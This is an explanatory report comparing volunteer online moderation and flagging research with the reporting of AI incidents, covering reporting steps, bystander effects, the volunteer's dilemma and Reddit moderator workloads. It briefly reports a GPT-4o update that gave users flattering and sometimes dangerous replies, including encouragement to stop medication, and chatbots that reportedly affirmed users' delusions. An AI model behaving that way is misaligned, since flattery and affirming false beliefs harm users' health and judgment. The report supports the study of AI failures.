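# What volunteer online moderation teaches about crowdsourced reporting of AI incidents

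## How AI failures are reported and why moderation is a fair comparison

AI incident reporting means telling someone who can respond that an AI system has caused harm or behaved in a way that could. AI developers run their own reporting channels, from thumbs-down buttons to security mailboxes. Public databases also collect accounts of AI failures, and some of them depend on volunteers and small nonprofits. Online communities have relied on unpaid people for similar work for much longer. On discussion sites, encyclopedias and social networks, users report posts that break the rules, and volunteers decide what to do about them. Researchers have studied this work for two decades, and their findings suggest when volunteers keep up with reports and when they fall behind.

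An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused, or nearly caused, harm, although some laws and databases leave out near misses. A hazard is a condition that could lead to an incident but has not yet. A flaw is any behaviour or condition of an AI system that allows a breach of a safety, security or similar policy, whether or not harm has followed. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the three words in much the same way, but reserves "incident" for events where the harm, loss or policy violation has already happened. In online moderation, a flag is a user's short report that something needs review, usually made by pressing a button. A volunteer moderator is an unpaid community member with the power to review such reports and act on them.

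### From a wrong dose to an answer

An AI medical scribe turns the conversation in a doctor's appointment into a draft clinical note. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) describe a hospital system that collects clinicians' comments on such a product. They say these comments could reveal a tendency to make mistakes when a patient must take a medicine on a schedule. For example, a draft might list a tablet as a daily dose when the patient should take it every second day. If the doctor corrects the draft before the patient takes any tablets, the error is a near miss, and so an incident in the wide sense. The scribe's tendency to get schedules wrong is a flaw, and it is also a hazard because it could harm the next patient.

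The doctor completed the first step, noticing the error, because they knew the right dose. A patient reading the same note might have missed it.

The second step is submitting a report, and people can easily give up here. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found no feedback mechanism in 8 of them. They also watched 13 eBay users try a prototype feedback tool. Participants with a trivial complaint went straight to the thumbs-down, but some whose scenario involved serious harm thought the thumbs looked like a vote and searched the menus for a reporting option or customer support instead. This is a small sample from one company, but the confusion is not new. Crawford and Gillespie (2014), in *What is a flag for?*, called flags "a thin form of communication". On the video service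 Vine, for example, users could report a post but could not say why.

The next step is triage, which means sorting incoming reports by urgency and validity before anyone investigates them. A report of a wrong dose should be handled before a complaint about tone. This requires a form that distinguishes the two, since a thumbs-down alone looks the same in both cases. As Crawford and Gillespie described it, YouTube's flagging menu asked users to choose a category, and the company immediately reviewed flags in some categories, such as sexual content involving minors.

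Somebody then has to check the report, which for an AI system usually means trying to reproduce the failure. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a fault they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it (through a website, say, or another company's product) and the user's location. Most of the 12 reporting systems in that survey collected only the model's name, or left the rest to an open text box. The hospital can check reports more easily than most, because the scribe's text and the doctor's edits accompany the comment.

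The fifth step is passing the report to someone who can act. The hospital cannot rebuild the scribe, but it can send the finding to the scribe's maker and warn its own clinicians to check medication schedules. Elsewhere, a report often stops with whoever received it first. Longpre and colleagues found that recipients do not share reports with other organisations by default, so a person who discovers a flaw common to several models has to notify each developer separately.

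Finally, the reporter should get an answer. In most of the products that Frik and colleagues examined, nothing told users what would happen to their feedback, and some of the eBay participants doubted that anyone would read it. A few users of AI companion apps interviewed for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) described deflection, blame or silence when they tried to report harmful experiences. One got a "wall of legalese" from a moderator who suggested that the user had probably tried to trick the model past its safeguards. The interviews cannot show how common such treatment is.

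### Why reports from outside matter

Developers of generative AI services rely on people as well as automated monitoring to report failures. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed Microsoft's records from June 2020 to February 2024. People rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services.

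"People" here includes engineers as well as customers, so the share of incidents reported from outside the company is lower than 38.3%, by an unknown amount. "Incident" in these records means any service failure, including slow responses and failed deployments, whether or not it caused harm. Part of the gap probably exists because the generative AI services were new. Almost half of them (45.9%) were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software. Monitoring has advanced since then. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes providers that screen inputs and outputs with automated classifiers in real time and then run slower checks on the logs.

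One cause of the gap, that monitors can miss bad output when a service is running normally, will be harder to remove. A typical monitor in the Microsoft data raised an alarm when more than 4% of calls to a service failed within an hour. An AI scribe that writes the wrong dose would not count towards that 4%, because the request went through and returned text. Chen and colleagues classified 14.5% of the serious incidents they studied in detail as cases where the service ran normally but the output was bad, and they note that users often identified them. Sidhu and colleagues argue that some harms, especially those spread thinly over many people, may come to light only if the people affected report them.

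Human reports were also fairly reliable. In the generative AI services, 6.6% of them were false alarms, compared with 11.0% of monitors' alerts. But human reports took longer to deal with. Engineers had to reassign 14.3% of them to a different team, compared with 9.3% of monitors' alerts. Monitors also often attached diagnostic data and a link to a troubleshooting guide, which human reports usually lacked.

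An episode from April 2025 shows the value of outside reports and the limits of feedback buttons. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users began posting examples of flattering and sometimes dangerous replies, including encouragement to stop taking medication. About a week later the company withdrew the update. Dai and colleagues treat the posts as essential to that decision. According to Frik and colleagues, OpenAI listed a new training signal, based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, as one of the causes. So the clicks had helped to produce a fault that users then exposed by complaining on social media. But social media favours failures that are funny or shocking enough to spread, and a scribe's trouble with alternate-day tablets is unlikely to get the same attention.

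Reports can also describe harm that builds up over weeks of private conversation. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) covers 185 accounts of mental health harm, 95 from the people affected and 90 from others, such as relatives and friends. Raters found descriptions consistent with delusional beliefs in 102 of the accounts, and in 50 of those the chatbot had reportedly affirmed the belief. The accounts are unverified and come from people who chose to report harm, so they are a reason to investigate but cannot establish how common such cases are or whether the chatbot caused them.

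### Measuring whether a system responds

A reporting system is responsive if people review reports soon enough to be useful, the reports reach someone who can act on them, and reporters get an answer. We can roughly measure these by the time from submission to review, the share of reports that lead to action, and the share of reporters who hear back.

The European Union already requires something close to this for illegal content online. Under Article 15 of its Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, hosting services must publish how many notices they received, what action they took and the median time it took. Article 16 requires them to confirm receipt of a notice "without undue delay", in Prighter's text. They must also handle notices in a timely and diligent way and tell the reporter what they decided, according to Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún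 na Meán (2024). Automattic, the owner of Tumblr, published such figures for the second half of 2025, and the European Commission dates the first platform reports in a common format to February 2026. These rules don't cover a scribe's wrong dose, but they show that a service can count the notices it receives and publish figures on how it handled them.

Platforms seem to do worst at responding to the people who report content. The consultancy KPMG tallied the 2024/2025 audits under the Act and found that 43% of the audit reports gave a negative opinion on the duty to send reporters a timely decision with their options for redress, more than for any other duty. The audited companies are very large platforms with paid staff.

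A higher share of reports acted on is not always better, because a good system also rejects bad reports. Crawford and Gillespie recount how Facebook removed a still of two men kissing, from the British soap opera *EastEnders*, after several users flagged it as graphic sexual content. Facebook later restored the picture and apologised, but the removal would have counted as a success if measured only by the share of reports acted on. Median time to action can also mislead, because it leaves out reports that are still waiting.

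The reports still waiting are the backlog, meaning reports received but not yet reviewed. Its weekly growth is simple to work out:

growth = reports arriving − (volunteers × hours each × 60 ÷ minutes per report)

A small public database of AI failures might have five volunteers who each give four hours a week. If each report takes 20 minutes to review, they can review 60 a week. If 90 arrive weekly, the backlog grows by 30 a week and reaches 390 after 13 weeks. Volunteers who review the oldest reports first would then take six and a half weeks to reach a new one.

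If one volunteer leaves at the start, the other four can review 48 reports a week. The backlog then grows by 42 a week and reaches 546 after the same 13 weeks, with a wait of more than eleven weeks. Losing one fifth of the team makes the backlog grow 40% faster. To keep up with 90 new reports a week, the original five would each have to work six hours a week, and the remaining four would each have to work seven and a half, nearly double what they agreed to.

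The figures are invented, and a real team could also merge duplicate reports, check less so that each report takes 13 minutes, or narrow what it accepts. A database that takes near misses and hazards will receive more reports than one that takes only realised harm. Sidhu and colleagues similarly warn that widening the scope of mandatory reporting may add to the burden, particularly where people must review each report by hand. Triage helps mainly by getting the wrong-dose report reviewed sooner, and it doesn't reduce the total unless it also discards or merges reports.

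### How far the comparison with moderation goes

Crawford and Gillespie described users who flag posts as a "volunteer corps of regulators", and much of these users' experience would be familiar to the doctor with the faulty scribe. In *Cleaning Up the Streets*, Zhang, Montague and Jhaver (2023) interviewed 25 people who had recently flagged something on social media, most of them from marginalised groups. The interviewees flagged partly because they expected others to do the same, which would make everyone's feed cleaner. They mostly had to guess what happened after they flagged something. YouTube thanked them and sent nothing more, while Facebook gave them a page for tracking the status of each flag.

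Volunteer moderators receive the reports people send with that button, and this part of their work most closely resembles that of the imagined database team. Both groups read complaints in their spare time, many of the complaints are vague or mistaken, and neither group controls how many arrive. Whatever wears moderators down or keeps them going can reasonably be expected to affect people who review AI reports in a similar way, but this is an inference that the research on moderation did not test on AI reporting.

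The comparison is weakest when reports are checked and when they are handed to someone who can act. A moderator who opens a flag sees the post itself, while someone who receives an AI report may see only a description of a one-time event in a private session, on a model version the developer has since replaced. Dai and colleagues point out that a report may lack the information needed to reproduce the problem, and that some reports concern a drift over weeks rather than a single reply.

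The moderator can also remove the post, which usually settles the matter, but no equivalent single action fixes a flaw in a model. Chen and colleagues found that a single symptom, such as an odd output, could come from faulty hardware, a wrong setting, a bug or the customer's own misuse. Only the operator has the logs needed to tell these causes apart.

Reviewers can often conclude very little from a single AI report, because what matters is the pattern across many. Dai and colleagues compare this to VAERS, the United States system for reporting adverse events after vaccination. Doctors had noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination, but only later analysis of the pooled reports showed that the raised risk appeared to be limited to younger men. A moderator can deal with a rule-breaking post without knowing about any other, but someone who has reviewed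 a puzzling AI report may have to keep it open until similar ones arrive.

How much these differences matter depends on who runs the reporting system. The hospital can immediately tell its clinicians to stop relying on the scribe for medication schedules, which is similar to a moderator taking down a post. A developer can change the product, but it can also ignore the reports. An outside database has little information beyond what reporters send it and cannot change the product, so it relies on publicity, legal pressure and any working relationship it has with the developer.

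## Who presses the report button when others are watching

When many people have seen the same problem, each of them can leave the reporting to someone else. Psychologists use the term diffusion of responsibility for the tendency to feel less obliged to act when others could act instead, and they have observed it many times in face-to-face emergencies. The evidence on report buttons is thinner and less consistent, and most of it comes from mock social networks.

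### The seizure experiment

Psychologists took up the question after the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964. According to *Bystander Effect*, by Barleben and O'Mahony, people believed that neighbours had heard her cries for help and wanted to know why nobody came. Darley and Latané tested one possible reason in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). They let students overhear what sounded like another participant having an epileptic seizure. Some students believed that nobody else could hear it, while others believed that one or four more people were listening out of sight.

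According to the textbook page *bystander apathy*, 85% of students who thought they were the only listener responded to a seizure, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. Students who thought others were listening were also slower to report it. Personality and background mostly did not predict who would help.

If five real listeners had each decided independently, with a 31% chance of responding, at least one would have responded about 84% of the time, so the person having the seizure would have been no safer than with one listener.

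Van Rossum (2019) notes in an entry for the Perpetrator Studies Network that the students who did nothing seemed, if anything, more emotional than those who reported. Darley and Latané thought these students had felt torn until the moment to act had passed.

*Bystanding or standing by?* (Obermaier, Fawzi and Koch, 2016) summarises the five steps that Latané and Darley later described. A bystander has to notice the event, judge it to be an emergency, feel responsible, work out how to help and then decide to do it. A doctor whose AI scribe has written the wrong dose faces much the same sequence. Other witnesses mainly affect whether the bystander feels responsible, because each person mentally shares the responsibility with everyone else present.

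The presence of others doesn't always make people less likely to act. *Using Social Influence Technique as a Tool to Reduce the Diffusion of Responsibility* (Kuś and Kocimska-Bortnowska, 2023) reviews earlier research in which responsibility spread more when a situation was hard to interpret. When the danger was obvious, the effect could disappear or reverse. In one study that staged a sexual assault in a car park, most participants were more likely to react in a group than alone, perhaps because they expected the others to back them up.

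### The volunteer's dilemma

In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described a similar problem as a game, the volunteer's dilemma, in which people stay silent out of calculation. Suppose N people witness a failure. Each of them gains b if at least one person reports it, and nothing otherwise. Anyone who reports it loses c, which is smaller than b.

A lone witness will always report, because b is larger than c. With two or more witnesses, each would prefer that somebody else reported. Let q be the probability that each witness stays silent. A witness who reports gets b − c. One who stays silent gets b only if at least one of the N − 1 others reports, so the average benefit of staying silent is b(1 − q^(N−1)).

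If reporting were the better choice, everyone would report, and then any one of them could save the cost by stopping. If silence were better, nobody would report, and any one of them would gain by starting. When all the witnesses behave alike, the situation is therefore stable only when the two choices are worth the same:

b − c = b(1 − q^(N−1)), which gives q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1))

The probability that nobody reports is q^N, or (c/b)^(N/(N−1)). The table shows the results when the burden of reporting is a fifth of the benefit each witness gets from a report (c/b = 0.2).

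| Witnesses | Chance that each stays silent | Chance that nobody reports | Average number of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 4% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 67% | 13% | 1.7 |
| 10 | 84% | 17% | 1.6 |
| 100 | 98% | just under 20% | 1.6 |

In the game, the chance that none of ten witnesses reports is 17%, because each witness becomes less willing to report as the group grows. If each were as willing as a member of a pair, the chance would be about one in ten million. The average number of reports barely changes with group size, so a failure seen by 100 people produces about as many reports as one seen by two.

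As the group grows, the chance that nobody reports rises toward a ceiling of c/b, which is 20% here. Halving c, the burden of reporting, would halve the ceiling to 10%. A shorter form would reduce c, and so would anything only the reporter gains, such as seeing a contribution published.

These results depend on strong assumptions: all witnesses find reporting equally burdensome, benefit equally if someone reports, know how many witnesses there are, and care only about their own gain. The results also require that witnesses decide without seeing what the others do, and that one report is enough to solve the problem. Real witnesses differ, and one person angry enough to report regardless would remove the risk that nobody does.

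The calculation also assumes that nobody has a special role. The game has other stable outcomes, in which the same person always reports and the rest never do. Every witness would do at least as well in those outcomes as in the mixed one, but the witnesses need a way to know whose job it is to report.

Many people who use flags doubt that one report is enough. One of the 25 people Zhang and colleagues interviewed thought moderators might ignore a single flag but act on several. Another "liked" offensive posts so that they would spread and more people would flag them. The presence of other witnesses can give someone who thinks this way a reason to report, because they believe each extra flag makes the earlier ones more likely to work.

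### Experiments with online bystanders

Early online experiments mostly measured how people responded to requests for help. Kuś and Kocimska-Bortnowska describe one from 2000, in which people in a chat room took longer to answer a request when more users were logged in. In a 2015 experiment on a simulated social network, participants responded similarly whether 4 or 14 others had apparently seen a request. The number of witnesses made no difference when the request was for a charitable donation.

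To test reactions to bullying, Obermaier and colleagues showed students a screenshot of a university Facebook group in which one member asked for lecture notes and another replied with harsh insults. A line above the posts showed how many members had already seen them. The students then rated how responsible they felt and whether they would intervene, on five-point scales.

In the first experiment, with 66 students in the analysis, it made no measurable difference whether 24 or 5,025 people had seen the posts. The students had rated 24 as a fairly large number, so the researchers may have been comparing two large audiences.

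The second experiment, with 266 students, varied the audience size and used milder insults for half the participants. Average felt responsibility was 2.50 with two witnesses, 1.95 with 24, 2.37 with 224 and 2.12 with 5,025. It was highest with the smallest audience but did not fall steadily as the audience grew.

Obermaier and colleagues compared audiences of 2 and 5,025 and found that students felt less responsible with the larger audience, and that those who felt less responsible were less willing to intervene. Apart from this indirect effect, they found no direct effect of audience size on willingness. The total effect was small, at −0.17 on a standardised scale where zero means no effect. More severe insults increased willingness by about as much (+0.20).

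Even this may be an overestimate. The researchers kept only participants who could roughly recall the number of witnesses, which removed 174 of the 440 people recruited for the second experiment. Many users of a real site probably wouldn't notice the number either. The students also only said what they would do, and "intervene" could mean replying to the bully as well as pressing a button.

Kuś and Kocimska-Bortnowska counted how often people actually clicked a "Report" button. They told 168 people in Poland that they were testing a prototype social network and gave them seven minutes to explore it. The instructions asked them to use the button if they saw aggressive behaviour. Every participant then saw eight abusive comments that one automated account had posted on another's profile. The supposed victim asked other users to report them. Some participants saw each comment marked "viewed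 1 time", and others saw "viewed 42 times". For half the participants, the victim's request also ended with the sentence "every reaction will help".

Participants reported an average of 5.58 out of eight comments when the counter showed one view, and 3.49 when it showed 42. Most of this gap came from the group that saw the extra sentence, where the average was 6.71 with one view and 3.40 with 42. Without the sentence, the average was 4.44 with one view and 3.57 with 42, and the researchers did not list this smaller difference as statistically significant.

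The encouragement therefore worked only when participants thought they were the sole witness. Telling people that every reaction helps seems to have no effect in a crowd, which is where a platform would most want it to work. This may be because "every reaction" suggests that other people will react too, but the experiment did not test that explanation. Participants may also have suspected that the network was fake.

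A view counter shows only that other people were present. *Do You Care Who Flagged This Post?* (Bhandari, Ozanne and colleagues, 2021) examined what happens when users can see who is already moderating. In a preregistered two-day experiment on a simulated social network, participants saw harassing comments that appeared to have been flagged already. The site attributed the flags to other users or to an AI system, or did not say who had flagged them. Later, participants saw another harassing comment that no one had dealt with.

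Participants were less likely to flag the new comment if they had seen who flagged the earlier ones. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that people thought their own effort wasn't needed when they could see a moderator at work. Every group saw flagged comments, so the experiment tested the effect of identifying the moderator, but not whether moderation itself discourages flagging. Whether the earlier flags came from users or AI also had an indirect effect on flagging, through participants' beliefs about what was normal on the site.

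Researchers can change what people think their job is instead of changing who is watching. In *Moral judgment of objectionable online content*, Vahed, Goanta and colleagues asked 294 social media users in the European Union to like, dislike or report 66 images, a third of which showed something morally bad, such as violence or racist propaganda. They told about half the participants that they were "user content moderators" responsible for identifying inappropriate content. The others responded as they normally would.

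The appointed moderators reported about 2.3 percentage points more of the images, roughly 15.6% compared with 13.3%. Almost all the reports were about the morally bad images, so the difference on those was about seven points. The effect was modest, but it took only a sentence or two of instructions to produce. The study did not vary the number of witnesses, so it cannot show whether having a role makes people less influenced by a crowd. Participants also had to decide whether to report every image, whereas users scrolling through a real feed can move on without deciding.

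### What silence does to people who report

Regular users of a platform learn whether reporting is worth the trouble, while participants in a one-off experiment do not. In interviews by Zhang and colleagues, several people said they became less likely to flag posts after a platform ignored their flags or gave them no update. One had begun to "pick and choose" which posts to report. Another did not report a post accusing a sexual assault victim of lying, because she expected Twitter to treat it as an opinion.

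People who heard nothing back also had to guess whether their reports had succeeded. Three interviewees assumed that a platform had removed a post when it stopped appearing in their own feeds. Some went back to check on posts they had flagged. When the researchers asked for improvements, interviewees described something like parcel tracking, with a confirmation, updates on the stage of the review and a final decision.

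Many of them kept flagging anyway. More than half thought every user had a responsibility to flag, and one compared it to picking up plastic bottles, which helps even if it can't clean up the whole environment. This is nearly the opposite of diffusion of responsibility. But Zhang and colleagues recruited people who had flagged something recently, so anyone who had given up completely was unlikely to be in the sample. The interviews therefore probably understate how much silence discourages people.

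Vahed and colleagues found a related pattern in which participants who distrusted Facebook reported a median of 13.6% of the images, compared with 18.2% for those who trusted it. The figures for YouTube, Instagram and Twitter differed in the same direction. Disappointment with earlier reports could explain this, but so could a general dislike of platforms removing content.

Others report to an outside organisation instead of the platform. Quint et al. (2026), in *Bystanders and Reporters*, surveyed 699 people who had reported potentially illegal posts to REspect!, an independent German reporting service. When asked why they had not relied on the platform's own button, respondents most often complained that platforms failed to enforce the rules. Many also trusted REspect! to be thorough and fair. An outside service can evidently attract reporters when platforms don't enforce their rules, although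 the survey reached only people willing to make the extra effort to use one. Quint et al. cite earlier German research in which 34% of the public had reported content to a platform and only about 5% to an outside organisation.

### Whose complaints get counted

The people who do report differ from users as a whole. The REspect! reporters leaned strongly to the left, and they were more educated and much more politically active than a sample of 1,353 people chosen to resemble the German population. For example, 84% of the reporters had signed a petition in the past year. When asked why they report content in general, 35% said it was their civic duty, while relatively few mentioned personal experience of hate speech. A small group of frequent reporters sent a disproportionate share of the reports.

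The survey was voluntary, and an estimated 5% to 11% of reporters took part each month, so it probably overrepresents the most committed. It is still valuable because Quint et al. studied people who had actually filed a report, while the flagging experiments rely on staged situations.

Reporters also judge the same words differently depending on the target. *Social bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (Enock, Margetts and Bright, 2025) describes five preregistered experiments, each with 310 to 320 Americans. Participants read 24 abusive and 24 mildly critical comments under a news story and flagged any they found offensive and would normally want to report. The comments were about people on one side or the other of a dispute over party politics, vaccination, climate change or abortion. In the last experiment, which was about abortion, participants saw comments about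 both sides.

Participants were good at telling abuse from criticism. They flagged between 47% and 60% of the abusive comments, depending on the experiment, and less than 4% of the critical ones. But they consistently flagged more of the abuse aimed at their own side. In the experiment on party politics, they flagged 50.5% of the abuse aimed at their own side and 43.8% of the abuse aimed at the other. The gap was widest in the first abortion experiment (65.4% versus 53.7%) and narrowed when participants saw both sides abused in the same feed (60.4% versus 56.6%).

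The bias differed between groups. In the party politics experiment, only Republicans favoured their own side (54.9% and 41.8%), while Democrats flagged abuse of both parties at almost the same rate. In the second abortion experiment, supporters of abortion rights showed the bias when flagging abuse, while opponents showed it only when flagging criticism.

A count of flags therefore depends on how bad the content is, who happened to see it and how much they identified with the target. It also leaves out whatever people saw but did not report. In a survey by the British regulator Ofcom, which Enock and colleagues cite, only 20% of internet users had reported the last harmful content they came across. Reporting rates were much higher in the experiments, but these showed people a flag under every comment, reminded them to use it and included some extreme abuse.

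Personal requests can also distort the count. Kuś and Kocimska-Bortnowska cite research in which people accepted responsibility more readily when a victim asked them directly. Some of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed had flagged posts because a friend asked. Most of them said they first checked whether they agreed, but one said he might flag a post without looking at it. Direct requests may overcome diffusion of responsibility, but not all the additional reports are independent judgements.

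### What users of AI systems may assume

A person who gets a bad answer from a popular chatbot may not report it because one of its millions of other users has probably complained, or because the developer monitors the system and probably knows already. The experiments on view counts and visible moderators suggest that both thoughts could reduce reporting. This is an inference, because those experiments studied people abusing other people on social networks, and AI failures differ in ways that could strengthen or weaken the effect.

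An AI conversation is usually private, and no counter shows how many other people have seen the answer. The user may therefore feel like the only witness, and sole witnesses reported the most in the Polish experiment. But the underlying flaw may affect thousands of users, and someone who thinks of the problem as "the chatbot gets doses wrong" rather than "it got my dose wrong" is again one of many witnesses.

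AI failures can also be hard to recognise as emergencies. A wrong dose in a neatly written note looks much less alarming than a seizure or a string of insults, and bystanders tend to feel less responsible for acting when a situation is unclear. People may also hesitate to report a private conversation because a stranger might then read it. Some of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed worried about moderators seeing their personal information even when they flagged a public post.

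The doctor with the faulty scribe has another reason not to report it. Correcting the draft takes a few seconds and protects the patient, so the doctor gains little personally from also sending a report. In the volunteer's dilemma, this lowers b and leaves c unchanged.

Users may also be wrong to believe that monitoring has caught the error, because monitors can miss bad output from a service that is otherwise running normally, as the Microsoft records showed. A developer most needs user reports in these cases, but a message such as "our systems continuously check for errors" could persuade users that they don't need to report. The experiment by Bhandari and colleagues makes this risk plausible, but it measured flagging on a mock social network, so a developer would need to test the message on its own users.

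Suppose 200 doctors in the hospital come across the scribe's dosing errors, and for each of them the effort of reporting is a fifth as large as the benefit. Under the assumptions of the volunteer's dilemma, the hospital would receive 1.6 reports on average and would have almost a 20% chance of receiving none. One report might be enough to fix a broken button, but the hospital may need a dozen to recognise that the scribe makes errors with alternate-day tablets. Real doctors would not follow the formula exactly, but a hospital that receives two reports still cannot conclude that only two doctors have seen the problem. It could learn more by asking a few named doctors to check every medication schedule for a week and record what they find, including when they find nothing.

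## Reddit moderators, burnout and the report queue

On Reddit, a discussion site with many thousands of communities called subreddits, unpaid moderators from each community usually read the reports that users submit. Reddit logs what moderators do, and some moderator teams have let researchers study their logs, which show in unusual detail how volunteers handle reports.

### How a report reaches a moderator

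Users' reports go into the moderation queue, a private page listing everything that awaits review. Reddit's spam filters also add items to the queue, as does AutoModerator, a tool that each team programs with its own rules, such as a list of banned words. AutoModerator can flag a post and leave it up, or hold it until a moderator has looked at it. People who moderate several subreddits see the reports from all of them in one list. Moderators can approve a post, remove it, mark it as spam, lock the discussion to prevent replies, or dismiss further reports about it.

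Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, surveyed 110 moderators about how they use the queue. All but four used it, and just over half of those who did worked through at least part of it in order. Some started with the newest reports because those discussions were still active, while others started with the oldest because that seemed fairer. Some prioritized reports from users, and others first checked what AutoModerator had held back, in case it had caught an innocent post. A few looked for clusters of reports that might point to a bigger problem, which one moderator compared to a firefighter responding to several smoke alarms. Equally serious reports could therefore wait very different lengths of time, depending on which moderator opened the queue.

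The queue often doesn't contain enough information for a decision. More than 84% of the moderators at least sometimes left it to look for context, such as the rest of the conversation or the user's history. One moderator of a subreddit about books searched the web to check whether a cover belonged to a real book.

Some moderators skipped reports they felt unsure about and left them for a colleague. Some left a note to say so, but others mentioned no further action. Diffusion of responsibility could affect reviewers as well as witnesses if each moderator assumes that someone more experienced will take the difficult report. The survey did not measure how long skipped reports waited. Invitations went to the moderator teams of 1,400 subreddits and drew 110 responses, so the survey's percentages are only a rough guide to moderators in general.

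### When two moderators review the same report

Moderators can also waste time by unknowingly working on the same report. In the 2025 survey, 74.5% had experienced this, although most of them called it rare or occasional. It happened more often in large teams. One moderator, whose team almost always had a backlog, found the wasted time annoying. Another usually discovered the problem when trying to ban a user whom a colleague had already banned. Reddit shows when other moderators are active in the queue, but this moderator found the signals too subtle and unreliable to use.

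A year earlier, Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (*Modeling the Modqueue*, 2024) had used a computer simulation to estimate how much time such collisions could waste. Teams of two to ten simulated moderators shared a queue of 100 reports, each taking five units of time to review. Everyone saw the reports in the same order and picked the first unfinished one 60% of the time and the second otherwise. When one moderator finished a report, anyone else working on it had to abandon it and choose another.

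Ten moderators who never collided would clear the queue in 50 units of time (100 × 5 ÷ 10). The simulated team of ten took 208 on average, more than four times as long. Each member opened about 60 reports and completed ten. Increasing the team from two to ten reduced the time by only 35%, whereas perfect coordination would have reduced it by 80%.

On average, shuffling the queue differently for each moderator reduced collisions by 61% and completion time by 54%. Showing half the team the list in reverse order halved collisions. Some moderators in the 2025 survey had found similar solutions themselves, by starting from the bottom or middle of the queue.

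The simulation probably exaggerates the problem. Its moderators all worked at the same time without breaks, no new reports arrived, and nobody looked beyond the first two unfinished reports. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan warn that this baseline does not represent Reddit. Real volunteers log on at different hours, and one moderator in the survey had deliberately built a team across time zones. But extra volunteers will help less than expected if they all start at the top of the same list. A team reviewing AI reports could largely avoid this by having each volunteer claim a report before opening it, though it might still want two people to review the hardest reports independently.

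### How often moderators disagree

Moderators also sometimes reverse each other's decisions. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.3 million approvals and removals from 24 subreddits over the five years to November 2022. About one in seven cases were disputed, meaning that at least two moderators, human or automated, had taken opposite actions on the same item.

In 87% of these disputes, a bot acted first and a human acted last, usually to restore something the bot had removed. For example, AutoModerator removed a comment containing "entrenched" because a rule meant to block a banned topic matched the letters "tren".

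It is less clear how often human moderators disagreed with each other. Alipour and colleagues found that only 7.8% of disputes began and ended with a human, but also that disputes involving only humans accounted for 53.9% of the actions in disputed cases. Both figures could be right only if the average dispute among humans ran to more than 25 actions, which seems unlikely. The first figure implies that humans contradicted each other in about 1% of all cases, while the second implies such disputes made up about 7% of all actions.

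Trolling accounted for almost 10% of disputed cases but only 5% of undisputed ones, probably because moderators have to guess what the user intended. They rarely disagreed about formatting rules. When one human moderator reversed another's decision, the one who reversed it had served 51 days longer on average, which the researchers interpret as experts correcting less experienced colleagues. That difference is small, given that moderators in the 2025 survey averaged five years' experience. The researchers also treated the last action as the correct one, although the last moderator to act may just have been more persistent.

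These subreddits had all chosen to publish their logs, and most covered political or controversial subjects. The logs also leave out any disagreement that moderators settled in a private chat before acting. The figures therefore can't be used to predict how often reviewers of AI reports would disagree, although those reviewers would face similar questions about intent, such as whether a user had provoked a chatbot's bad answer. The bots' mistakes are more directly relevant, because a reporting system that rejects submissions automatically could make similar mistakes, so people need to check some of the rejections.

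### Work that other users never see

In *All That's Happening behind the Scenes*, Li, Hecht and Chancellor (2022) measured moderators' work using private logs from 126 subreddits and more than 900 moderators. They took 84 of the subreddits from a scheme that publishes logs. The other 42 came from a random sample of 400 subreddits whose moderators they asked for access.

The researchers sorted 64 kinds of action by how easily an outsider could detect them. Removing a comment leaves "[removed]" in its place, but other users see almost no trace when a moderator approves a reported post, dismisses a report or bans someone. These invisible actions made up 9% to 94% of human moderators' work, with a median of 43%.

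Across the whole sample, human moderators removed about 2,300 posts and comments a day and approved about 2,180. Counting only removals would miss almost half of these decisions. Bots performed 73% of all logged actions but did very little of the invisible work.

The logs do not record time spent answering users' messages or discussing cases with colleagues, so the true share of invisible work is probably higher. *Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work* (2022), by the same researchers, estimates that Reddit's moderators worked at least 466 hours a day in 2020. That work would be worth $3.4 million a year at commercial rates for content moderation.

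A few people did most of this work. For the 36 subreddits with at least ten human moderators, Li and colleagues calculated a Gini index, which is 0 when everyone does the same amount and approaches 1 when one person does everything. The median was 0.74. In a team of ten, that could mean one person doing 66% of the work, a second doing 24%, and the other eight sharing the remaining 10%. In one large news subreddit, a single moderator performed 72% of the actions.

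Team size is therefore a poor guide to how much a team can handle or how easily it could cope if someone left. In the imagined database of AI failures, losing one of five equally active volunteers made the backlog grow by 42 reports a week instead of 30. If one volunteer had been doing 72% of the reviewing and left, the other four would manage only about 17 of the 90 weekly reports, and the backlog would grow by 73 a week.

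### Why moderators quit

Burnout is exhaustion and detachment after sustained demands, and people who experience it often withdraw from the work. The material that moderators have to look at is an obvious possible cause. *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, a survey of content moderators, found that those who saw distressing content more often also reported more psychological distress.

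In *Why do volunteer content moderators quit?*, Schöpke-Gonzalez, Atreja and colleagues (2022) surveyed people who had moderated Facebook groups and subreddits, and examined whether their reasons for quitting were correlated with psychological distress, demographics or the characteristics of their communities. The volunteers' distress came from struggles with other moderators, harmful behaviour by the leaders of moderation teams, and having too little time, and these experiences were related to their reasons for quitting.

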